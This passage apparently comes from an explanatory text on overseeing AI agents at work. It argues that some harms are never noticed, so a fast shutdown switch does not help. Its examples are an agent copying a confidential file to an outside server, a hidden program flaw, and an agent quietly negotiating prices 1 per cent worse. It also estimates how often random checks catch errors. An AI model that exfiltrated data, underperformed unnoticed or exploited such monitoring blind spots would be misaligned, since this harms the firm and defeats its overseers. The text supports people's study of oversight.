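All these measures shorten the time between noticing a harm and ending it, or make the harm easier to notice. But people may never notice some harms. If the agent copies a confidential file to an outside server, the original stays where it was and nothing in the office looks different. A hidden flaw in a program may do nothing until somebody exploits it. In such cases *D* has no upper limit, and cutting the switch time from ten minutes to one second makes no difference.

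Slow losses are similar. Suppose the agent negotiates 2 million dollars' worth of purchases a year and gets prices 1 per cent worse than it could have. The firm loses 20,000 dollars a year, but no invoice looks wrong, and the agent may still be getting better prices than the staff did before. To notice the loss, the staff would have to know what a better negotiator could have achieved.

Random checks can help when an expert would recognise the harm on inspection. If one letter in 100 contains a damaging error and staff check five random letters a week, they will find the first error after about 20 weeks on average. Checking 50 a week would cut this to about two weeks. Both figures assume that staff recognise the error when they read it. If the error is bad advice that sounds right to everyone in the office, they could read every letter and never stop the system.
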